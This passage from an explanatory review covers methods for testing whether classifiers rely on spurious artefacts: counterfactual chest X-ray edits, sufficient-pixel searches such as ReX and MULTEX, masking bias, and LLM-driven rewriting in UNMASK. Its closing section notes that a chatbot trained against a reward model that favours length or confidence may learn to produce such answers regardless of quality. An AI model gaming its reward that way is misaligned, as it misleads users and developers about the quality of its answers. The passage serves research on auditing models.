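| | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 50% | −0.04 | 0.03 |
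| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The effects generally grow with the bias in the training data, which suggests that the edits measure reliance. But removing drains and adding them can give very different results. At 75%, removing drains changed the average by only 0.01, no more than for the classifier trained on balanced data. Adding drains raised it by 0.10, so an auditor who only removed drains would probably have missed this classifier's reliance on them.

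One possible reason for the difference is that patients with drains have other tubes or wires that the classifier also uses, and these would remain after the drain was removed. Incomplete removal of the drains would produce the same pattern. The disease is unlikely to explain the difference, because the test set was balanced between diseased and healthy images.

Pacemakers show the opposite pattern, possibly because they are hard to draw. In *MedDiME*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this kind of editing up to 40 times faster than an earlier diffusion method on 512 × 512 pixel images, but they tested only removing pacemakers because inserting them realistically is still difficult. A weak result from an insertion test may therefore mean only that the classifier didn't recognise the inserted object.

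An artefact can also affect the whole image. For example, technicians often X-ray very ill patients from the front while they lie down, and healthier patients from the back while they stand. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which the view was increasingly correlated with the disease. Editing the view changed 11% of predictions for the classifier trained on unbiased data and 47% for the one trained on the most biased data. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was a poor indicator of the problem.

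### Does the edit change only what it should?

These tests are informative only if the edit meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention, especially that it doesn't alter anything else that affects the prediction. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added a single disease to normal X-rays and found that four existing models also changed their scores for other diseases. They concluded that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another. But when the prompt asked for a condition other than an enlarged heart, radiologists often saw an enlarged heart in the edited images too, in 35% to 50% of them for most conditions and in 92% for fluid in the lung tissue. A model that reported an enlarged heart in these images may therefore have been correctly detecting one that the editor had added.

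The opposite failure is an edit that leaves the artefact in place. When Xing and colleagues edited devices in a Brazilian collection of X-rays, a separate classifier's output matched the intended result only 73% of the time. If a tube is still visible after an edit meant to remove it, the prediction may stay the same even though the model relies on the tube.

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) reduces unwanted changes by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside a learned mask. By the paper's criteria, 93.5% of 2,400 edits made the requested change, left other findings and devices alone, and had acceptable image quality. The other 6.5% would still matter in an audit if the failures were more common in images with tubes.

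A different problem is that an editor guided by the suspect classifier may leave the disease unchanged. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) show this in *PRISM* with an X-ray of a patient with effusion. The classifier associated effusion with a medical device, so the editor produced a "healthy" version without changing the diseased area. They present this as a failure and guide their own editor with text instead. The edited image does fail to show a healthy patient, but it is useful evidence that the classifier relies on the device. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes the related point that a highly realistic image may obscure the evidence the classifier used.

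The most direct way to check generated images is to test whether they predict results on real ones. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner. They edited test images to look as if they came from another make, then compared the change in performance with the change on real images from that scanner. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations, such as changes in brightness or sharpness. For mammograms it was 0.69, and the edited images underestimated the drop in performance. However, scanner type affects the whole image, so these results don't show that an editor can add or remove a drain accurately enough for an audit.

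## Can all the sufficient parts of an image be found by search?

CLEAR Image can only report on the segments it starts with, so it misses any artefact outside them. ReX, a free tool by Chockler and colleagues, starts with no segments. It covers and uncovers parts of the image until it finds a small group of pixels that is enough for the classifier to make the same decision, so it could find an artefact that nobody suspected, such as a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray.

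### Visible and masked pixels

ReX treats the classifier as a causal model with one variable for each pixel. The variable is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked (replaced with a fixed value, by default 0). The output variable is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same class as the original. Each pixel can affect the output but not other pixels.

Pixels can be treated as causally independent even though fluid leads doctors to insert a tube, because masking the fluid in an image file doesn't change the tube's pixels. Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels are correlated because of the events that produced the image, and that none of them causes another. Chockler and Halpern are less certain and suggest that some pixels may be causally connected. Independence is useful in an audit because the auditor wants to show the classifier a tube without fluid.

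A minimal sufficient pixel set has two properties:

- The classifier returns the original class when only these pixels are visible.
- No smaller part of the set is enough to do this.

This is an insertion test that starts from a blank image. In the toy classifier, sigmoid(−5 + 10F + 10T), neither the fluid nor the tube can hide the other's effect, because the test reveals each one while the other is masked. Chockler and colleagues prove that their definition agrees with Halpern's modified definition of actual causation, applied to the blank image instead of the original. The tube is only part of a cause in the original image, but in the blank image the masking of the tube is by itself an actual cause of the missing diagnosis.

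Kelly and Chockler (2025) add two definitions in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A set is necessary if masking it in the original image changes the class and masking any smaller part of it does not. A set is complete if it produces the class by itself, masking it changes the class, and no smaller part of it meets both conditions.

The table shows how these definitions apply to an image with fluid and a tube, for the toy classifier and for the joint classifier that requires both features.

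| Kind of set | Toy classifier | Joint classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient | {fluid} and {tube} | {fluid, tube} |
| Necessary | {fluid, tube} | {fluid} and {tube} |
| Complete | {fluid, tube} | {fluid, tube} |

The complete sets are identical, so they can't show whether the tube could produce a diagnosis by itself. The sufficient sets can.

These definitions depend only on which class ranks first, which can be a weak requirement when there are 1,000 classes. In one example, ResNet50, a widely used image network, labelled a photo "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. Given only the sufficient set, it still chose that label, but with a confidence of 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore let users require the sufficient set to keep a chosen share of the original confidence.

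Revealing more of the image can also change the label that a sufficient set produces. ResNet50 labelled a photo "ladybug" and gave the same label to a small set of its pixels. When Kelly and Chockler added at most 20 more pixels from the photo, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. Negative coefficients in CLEAR Image's equation raise the same difficulty. Kelly and Chockler's stricter definition requires the set to produce the same label under every masking in a chosen collection.

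### How the search works

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, which gives too many subsets to test. Even checking one candidate can be impractical. Running the model once shows whether the candidate is sufficient, but proving that it is minimal may require testing every smaller part of it, because a small part can be sufficient even when a larger part containing it is not. Chockler and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. There is no known method that always does this quickly.

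ReX therefore looks for an approximate answer:

1. It splits the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier with different combinations of them visible. There are 15 combinations, but one is the whole image, so this takes 14 runs.
2. It keeps the combinations that preserve the class and gives each rectangle a responsibility score. The score is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it, or 0 if there is none.
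3. It splits the successful rectangles into four and repeats the process. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, it keeps one visible while splitting the other, then swaps them.
4. It stops when a rectangle contains fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces have the same score.
5. It repeats all of this from 20 random starting partitions and averages the scores into a map.
6. It reveals pixels in order of their average score until the original class returns.

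This score favours features that can act alone. When each feature has its own rectangle, the tube scores 1 in the toy classifier and 1/2 in the joint classifier. The older degree of responsibility, calculated from the full image, is 1/2 in the toy classifier and 1 in the joint classifier. The paper is inconsistent about which measure ReX uses. Its definition and one of its examples use the new score, but the algorithm it describes counts how many other rectangles must be masked before this one becomes decisive, as the older measure does. An auditor who compares scores across images would need to know which measure applies, because the two rank a redundant artefact differently.

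The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, instead of doubling with each extra pixel. Kelly and Chockler report that finding every kind of set they define takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and 16 seconds on a newer network, Swin-T. In Chockler and colleagues' tests, the sufficient sets covered an average of 3% to 4% of the image for ResNet50 and 14% to 22% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of patches.

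One of the shortcuts could make the search miss an artefact. By default, ReX follows up only the smallest successful combination in each round. If the rectangle with the tube and the rectangle with the fluid both preserve the diagnosis, ReX examines one and drops the other. Restarting from other random partitions may find the dropped feature, but isn't guaranteed to.

### A second sufficient set on a small grid

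Suppose an X-ray consists of nine patches.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lung | lung | tube |
| B | lung | heart | lung |
| C | fluid | fluid | lung |

A classifier diagnoses effusion if it detects the tube in A3, or if it detects fluid in both C1 and C2. Masking any one patch doesn't change the diagnosis, so a test that masks one patch at a time would find no cause. There are 512 ways to mask the grid, and 320 of them preserve the diagnosis, but only two of those leave a minimal set of patches visible: {A3} and {C1, C2}.

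These two sets share no patches, so each is sufficient while the other is masked, and the diagnosis is overdetermined. A doctor shown only {C1, C2} would be reassured that the classifier uses the fluid. But {A3} lies wholly on the tube, which shows that the classifier can make the diagnosis without any fluid.

The necessary sets are {A3, C1} and {A3, C2}, which are also the complete sets. Each contains only half of the fluid, because the fluid no longer leads to the diagnosis once half of it is masked. A doctor who saw only one complete set might therefore think that the classifier ignored the other half.

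On a real image, no search could list all the sufficient sets, because there may be far too many. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. If the image is entirely green, any half of its pixels is a minimal sufficient set. An image of only 16 pixels would have 12,870 such sets.

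An auditor doesn't need to find every sufficient set of pixels. Most of these sets overlap, and an image of 16 pixels can contain at most 16 that don't. If the auditor already suspects the tube and has its outline, they can test whether it is sufficient by running the model once with everything else masked. The search is most useful for artefacts that nobody has thought of.

### How often do images have several sufficient sets?

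Chockler, Kelly and Kroening built MULTEX, a tool that finds several sufficient sets of pixels in one image. It starts from ReX's responsibility map and places a circular window on the image, masking everything outside it. If the classifier does not return the original class, MULTEX enlarges the window, and if that fails, it moves the window towards an area with higher responsibility. Once the classifier returns the original class, MULTEX trims the visible pixels to a nearly minimal set. It repeats this from random positions and keeps as many non-overlapping sets as it can.

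In one photo of a tennis player, which ResNet50 labelled "racket", MULTEX found three sufficient sets. Two included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third lay on the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. If the task is to recognise rackets, the shorts are an artefact, and a tool that stopped after one set could easily have missed them.

The table gives the share of about 3,900 ImageNet photos in which MULTEX found at least two sets with no overlap.

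| Network | Any confidence | At least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 98% | 13% |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 31% | 5% |

The large gap between the columns means many of these sets produce the right class with much less confidence than the whole photo does. If an effect should be defined so narrowly that its causes have nearly the same impact, the right-hand column measures overdetermination better. MULTEX can also miss sets, especially when their pixels are scattered, so some images may have more sets than it found.

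The earlier paper *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reached a similar conclusion by searching a fixed grid of patches. It reported about two sufficient sets per image when no overlap was allowed and about five when sets could share one patch. Chockler and colleagues consider its method too permissive because it can count a set as sufficient even if another class scores higher. With the method's usual confidence threshold, however, the original class still scored highest for 94% of the ImageNet photos they checked.

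Seeing several sufficient sets also helps people predict a network's behaviour. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which participants predicted a network's response to partly covered images. Their average accuracy was 57% without a diagram of several sufficient sets and 86% with one. Single heatmaps made no significant difference, and may have led participants to focus on one explanation.

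Redundancy also affects how researchers judge explanation tools. A common test masks pixels from most to least important and gives a lower, better deletion score if the classifier's confidence falls quickly. Chockler and colleagues object that this penalises an accurate map when an image has several sufficient sets. Their photo of a starfish, which contained four such sets, scored 0.32, compared with 0.10 for a photo of a bison with one area of high responsibility. The starfish scored worse because confidence stays high until the test has masked part of every sufficient set.

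### Making medical counterfactuals from sufficient sets

Sufficient sets are less useful when a classifier finds no disease. The classifier may also label a blank scan "healthy", and then the minimal sufficient set is empty. Chockler and Halpern add that a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank pixels by their importance for "no tumour".

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* instead looks for changes to a scan that would make the classifier find disease. Given a scan classified as healthy, the method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased, in which ReX has already found a sufficient or complete set of pixels. The method lists the pixel values in that set, places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and moves the values inside it step by step towards the nearest values on the list. If the class doesn't change,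 it tries a larger rectangle, and it stops once the result differs too much from the original scan.

The experiments covered 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had labelled negative. Using complete sets, the method changed the class of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. It changed the class of 67% of the skin images within a distance of 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model succeeded more often on skin images when larger changes were allowed, but sometimes replaced much of the original image. The GAN's images were unusually similar to one another, which suggests it had learned one simple way to change the class.

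This method doesn't train an image editor, so it avoids the risk that the editor has the same bias as the classifier. It also lets an auditor choose where to make the change, so they could place the rectangle outside the organ where the disease occurs. But it copies pixel values without their arrangement, so it would not reproduce the shape of a tube. If the class changes, the auditor learns that the classifier responds to those values in that place, and someone who knows the disease must judge whether it should. The experiments measured how small a change was needed but did not test whether the method could expose a known artefact.

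The paper also reports that no image in its two datasets had several sufficient sets. This contrasts with the ImageNet photos and with the 17% of X-rays that White and colleagues found to be overdetermined. Redundancy seems to depend heavily on the images, the classifier and the definition, so a figure from photographs can't be assumed to hold for medical scans.

### Does a classifier rely on the pixels that are sufficient?

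A sufficient set is evidence of reliance only if the classifier treats a mostly masked image much as it treats an ordinary one. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) give reason to question this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, by repeatedly masking the pixels that mattered least. On average, less than 5% of the pixels was enough for 99% confidence.

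People could make little sense of what remained. Four participants who saw only 5% of the pixels identified 19% of the photos. Guessing would give 10%, and people identify about 94% of whole photos. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the borders of the photos. In a photo of a traffic light they were in the sky, and in one of a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table.

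Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in meaningless parts of an image. Some of these parts look like ordinary artefacts, such as bamboo in a photo of a panda. Others might only show how the network reacts to an almost entirely blank image.

There is good evidence that masking itself affects predictions. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm photo in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. Across many photos, the model's wrong answers were largely unrelated to the image once a quarter of the image was black. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy"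 even though the tumour was still visible.

This bias can create false sufficient sets or hide real ones. Suppose a faint smudge adds 2 to the sum in the toy classifier. By itself it gives a probability of 0.05, too low for a diagnosis. If the black mask adds another 4, the probability rises to 0.73 and the smudge appears sufficient. If the mask instead subtracts 6, a tube alone gives a probability of only 0.27, and the search misses it.

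### Replies to the masking objection

Carter and colleagues responded by training new networks on the fragments alone. A ResNet18 trained and tested on 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for whole images and 51% for randomly chosen pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71% using 10% of the pixels. The fragments therefore contain patterns that predict the class of new images, and are not just a result of overconfidence.

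However, this shows that the patterns exist in the data, not that the original network relied on them. The experiment may also overstate how informative the pixels are. The original network had access to the whole image when the method chose which pixels to keep, so the positions of the kept pixels could carry information about its prediction. A new network could learn to predict the class from those positions.

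Fragments chosen for one network often fail on another. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same data reached only 25.8% on them. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports better transfer with a different way of choosing pixels. With 10% of the pixels, the correct class kept 58.8% of its probability on the network used to choose them and 53.6% on another. But with random pixels it kept 43.9% on the second network, so choosing them this way added only about 10 percentage points. Poor transfer is a reason not to treat a sufficient set as a fact about the data, though the audited network may still rely on it.

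Carter and colleagues found that sufficient sets were smaller for photos the networks misclassified than for those they got right. The networks were less confident about the misclassified photos, which would normally make the sets larger. This is the paper's most relevant evidence for an audit, because it links the size of a set found by masking to how the network handles the unmasked photo.

Another reply is to choose the mask more carefully. Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations with eight different mask colours and found that, for ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did. No colour is obviously neutral on an X-ray, because air is black and fluid is pale. An auditor can repeat the search with several masks and trust only the sets that are sufficient with all of them, as Kelly and Chockler's stricter definition requires. Their framework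 also allows a second image to supply the masked pixels, so an auditor could use a healthy contrast image, as CLEAR Image does. Kelly and Chockler's own experiments used only the value 0.

Developers can also train a network on masked images so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. When Jain and colleagues removed half the patches at random during training, ResNet-50 became much less likely to change its prediction when they later masked unimportant regions. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar benefit but calls this training only a partial solution. It proposes suppressing the masked regions inside the network instead, which worked much better than black or grey masks. A more basic problem for an audit is that retraining produces a different network, which may not rely on the same features as the one a hospital uses.

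Vision transformers offer a cleaner option, because an auditor can leave out a patch without replacing it. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer mostly kept its original prediction even when they removed large parts of the image this way, and it needed no retraining. ReX masks pixels by changing their values, so it would have to be adapted to leave out patches instead.

*Missingness Bias Calibration* proposes a correction called MCal that needs less computation because it adjusts the network's outputs without changing the network. It learns a linear formula that makes the predictions for masked images match those for the originals as closely as possible. For a classifier with two classes, the formula has only six numbers to learn. MCal improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans, but in an artefact search it could make some sets look sufficient when they are not, because it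 is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the evidence for it.

If the search finds a sufficient set on a tube, the most direct check is to run the classifier on realistic X-rays that show a tube but no fluid, including edited ones like those in *RadEdit*. If it diagnoses effusion in these too, the tube is a cause that matters in practice. If it doesn't, the tube may have been sufficient only against a blank background. Failing to find a sufficient set on the tube is much weaker evidence, because the search may have narrowed in on the fluid and never tested the tube alone.

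## How is reliance on artefacts in text tested?

Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, because anyone can delete a word or rewrite a sentence. But removing an artefact from a sentence can also change its meaning, in which case the prediction should change too.

Much of the research concerns natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). MNLI, a standard training dataset for the task, has two well-known artefacts. Crowdworkers often wrote contradictions by negating the premise, so words such as "not" and "never" are correlated with contradiction. Entailed hypotheses often reuse the premise's words, so word overlap is correlated with entailment.

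In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether a model mistakes word overlap for entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", although both hypotheses use only words from the premise. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained BERT, a widely used language network, on MNLI and tested it on HANS. BERT correctly classified 99.2% of the entailed pairs but only 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs. A large version of RoBERTa, a stronger network of the same kind, correctly classified 99.9% of the entailed pairs and 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs.

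These scores may exaggerate the networks' reliance on overlap. On MNLI pairs that have high overlap but no entailment, BERT scored 82.5% and RoBERTa 93.6%. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice. A network may therefore fail on HANS partly because it never learned that grammar.

### Edits that keep the correct label

Joshi and colleagues divide the features that researchers call spurious into two kinds by how they affect the correct label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that had neither. The first kind of feature, such as the title "Titanic" in a film review, scores low on both. The second kind, such as the word "not", scores high on necessity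 because deleting it often reverses the meaning, but low on sufficiency because its effect depends on the other words.

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on "Titanic" by swapping it for another title, which should not change the prediction. The same test is uninformative for "not", because even a perfect classifier would often change its prediction when the word is removed. In that case, the auditor wants to know whether the classifier predicts a contradiction because of "not" alone.

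*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) rewrites sentences to remove the suspicious wording while keeping the correct label the same, so the classifier's prediction should not change. The method also proposes the suspicious patterns itself, so nobody has to suspect them in advance.

### From 625 candidate patterns to ten

UNMASK first gives the language model GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and prompts it for surface patterns that are not essential to the task. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. For example, one rule returns true if the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. Because the patterns are code, UNMASK can use the same definition to count examples, check edits and later sort the training data.

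A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. On 5,000 MNLI examples, this process started with 625 candidate rules and kept 172 after removing duplicates and broken rules.

The next stage tests whether each pattern is correlated with a label. It uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. One pattern requires "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the examples with this pattern, 83% were contradictions, so the odds of a contradiction were nearly 5 to 1. Among the other examples the odds were about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio was about 10.

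With 172 patterns and three labels, some strong correlations will occur by chance. UNMASK therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires each correlation to appear again in held-out data. It then ranks the remaining patterns by odds ratio, by how many of the label's examples they cover and by how well they predict the label, and keeps the top ten.

UNMASK then tests whether a network relies on each pattern. For a quick screen, it takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one associated with it, and checks whether the network predicts the associated label unusually often. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. The screen only compares different sentences, so the final stage edits the sentences themselves.

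GPT-4o rewrites each example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the rewritten example without seeing the original label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. UNMASK measures how much the edit changes the network's probability for the label associated with the pattern. It counts the network as using the pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

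### Nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa

This test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. It confirmed the same patterns in all three training runs of each network. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT (percentage points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
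| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

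Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a network uses a pattern. That is true in general, but this pattern is a weak example because its test was inconclusive. The pattern was so rare that the test had only 27 pairs of sentences. The average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for some patterns that the test confirmed, but by the paper's calculation, a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting the effect.

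"Never", "none" and "no" are all on the list of negation words, so every example with the last pattern in the table also has the third, which both networks rely on. The falls of 7.4 and 7.9 points are almost equal, as they would be if negation caused most of both.

The edits are a more general source of doubt because they may change a pair's correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and judged that five no longer clearly had the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If an edit removed a contradiction and the network classified the new pair correctly, its probability for the original label could fall by almost 100 points. Five such cases in 50 could lower the average by nearly 10 points, about the size of the effects in the table. This is a worst case, since the five were borderline and all of them keep their original label on a more lenient reading.

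The difference between the two networks is stronger evidence, because both received the same edits. For three patterns, BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3. A change in meaning should have affected both networks, so BERT seems to depend on the wording in these cases.

### When patterns occur together

Many sentences contain several of the ten patterns. By default, UNMASK prompts GPT-4o to remove them all in one edit. This prevents redundant patterns from hiding one another's effects, but it means the measured fall is the effect of the whole edit. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this fall is only an upper bound on what each pattern contributes.

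Even a joint edit can leave the artefact in place. In one example, the hypothesis claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because no one knows how to build it. The edited version says that these temples "cannot" take that form because the construction style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A network that has learned to associate negation in general with contradiction could still use the negation in the edited version as a cue. The fall in probability is therefore an upper bound on reliance on the listed words, but it may understate reliance on negation in general.

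Redundancy matters more in the second set of experiments, which uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. UNMASK again selected ten patterns. Six involved words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which are artefacts if a classifier treats any mention of a group as toxic. Removing co-occurring patterns together lowered the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned by 43 points for religious words, 52 points for names of ethnic, religious or racial groups, and 67 points for insults such as "idiot". Both networks met the criterion for all ten patterns.

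Ravuru and Srivastava then ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others. For BERT, nine patterns still passed, but interjections did not (p = 0.068), although the joint edit had lowered the probability by 24 points. Ravuru and Srivastava describe interjections as "not individually sufficient" to shift predictions, but removing a pattern tests whether it is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. Interjections may have no effect, in which case the whole 24-point drop came from the patterns removed with them. Or they may have an effect that an insult in the same comment hides. Adding an interjection to comments that contain none of the other patterns would distinguish these two explanations.

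The rules can also help repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to sort training comments into balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer. Its accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of identity and toxicity label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with groups labelled by hand.

### Do film reviewers' words have no effect?

BERT learned to separate positive from negative film reviews in two collections, IMDB and SST-2. UNMASK found ten lists of words in each, such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Eight lists for IMDB and five for SST-2 occurred often enough to test. The most surprising result is that none of these counted as used. The average fall in probability was 0.67 percentage points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

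Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. In their view, sentiment words express the label itself, so they are what the task measures rather than a shortcut. They take the result as a sign that the test correctly rejects patterns that are not artefacts.

However, the test measures whether a prediction depends on certain words, and those words can be legitimate evidence. In the toxicity results, removing insults produced the largest fall, even though "idiot" expresses toxicity much as "terrible" expresses disapproval. Whether a word expresses the label therefore can't explain why one test found a large effect and the other found almost none.

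Overdetermination is a more likely explanation. The edited review must still be negative, so it has to contain another sign that the reviewer disliked the film. IMDB reviews average 231 words, which is long enough to include complaints about the plot or the acting.

Another result supports this explanation. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions inside BERT that correspond to the eight IMDB lists, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. They note that this method is much coarser than deleting words, and it may have erased sentiment in general. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the network had learned to ignore the listed words.

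An insertion test would settle this. Joshi and colleagues give the example of adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review to see whether the review becomes positive. An auditor could similarly add "terrible" to plot summaries that express no opinion. If BERT's probability of a negative review rose sharply, the word would be sufficient, and overdetermination would explain the earlier result. If the probability barely changed, BERT's prediction would not depend on the word.

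An auditor could also look for every group of words that is enough by itself to produce the model's prediction. *What made you do this?* (2018) masked words in beer reviews and counted the sufficient subsets in each review. If a film review contained several separate sufficient subsets, that would show directly why deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction. In a small example from *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020), the words "how tall" were sufficient for a question classifier to predict a numeric answer, but no feature of the question was necessary.

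Neither test would show that "terrible" is an artefact. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a strict view that, in language understanding, every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious. On this view, even "terrible" should not determine the label, because a reviewer can write "far from terrible". The relevant test keeps the word but reverses the meaning. The 2020 paper on sufficient and necessary features includes such a case. Its sentiment classifier treated "not" as sufficient for a negative label, and it still labelled three rewritten sentences negative although their meaning was positive. Deleting "not" changed the label to positive.

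### Tracing a prediction back to the training examples

UNMASK finds artefacts by counting patterns in the data and then testing the network, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues start from the network's mistakes and combine two kinds of attribution. Feature attribution scores the words in the input that the network is classifying. Instance attribution finds the training examples that most influenced the prediction. Their combined method, training-feature attribution, scores the words in those influential examples. One version calculates how much a slight change to each word would change the example's influence.

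The combination can reveal patterns that neither method shows alone. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so highlighting important words in the test sentence can't show that overlap matters. Training examples, however, contain both shared and unshared words, so if the method highlights only the shared ones, a reader can see that the network learned to rely on overlap. In tests on overlap, the best version ranked a shared word first in 81% of cases, compared with 17% for random choice. Results depended heavily on how the method chose influential examples, with two other versions scoring below 40%.

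These scores only suggest candidates, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend checking each one by editing inputs. In a classifier of toxic tweets, the combined method flagged words and symbols such as "white", "you", "@" and "!". Masking "white" flipped 33% of predictions and masking "you" flipped 14%, compared with 2% for a random word. Masking removes a word or symbol, so a low figure, such as 8% for "!", could mean either that it has little influence or that the rest of the text carries the same information.

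Another check reversed the meaning of the input. A network that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage seemed to respond to the form "Is X the same as Y?" Replacing "the same as" with "different from" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed. This test works even if the network has several cues for its original answer, because the failure to change exposes the problem.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also hid artificial artefacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 47% with the combined method, 32% with feature attribution and 4% with instance attribution. The study was small and used only examples the classifier had got wrong. The method needs such examples, and they are hard to collect if nobody knows what the artefact is. They help because the artefact suggests a different label from the correct one, so the prediction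 is less likely to be overdetermined.

### Surface cues in reward models

The same problem affects chatbot training. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's responses, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or confident answers regardless of their quality, the chatbot may learn to produce them.

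Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested such cues in *RATE* by asking a language model to rewrite responses with one attribute changed. However, the rewriter also changes other things. In one experiment, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. When the rewriter made the review begin with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Simply comparing the two scores would suggest that the reward model penalises initial vowels.

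To solve this, Reber and colleagues rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. When they applied this method to real reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than when they compared long and short responses. They suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from poor measurement.

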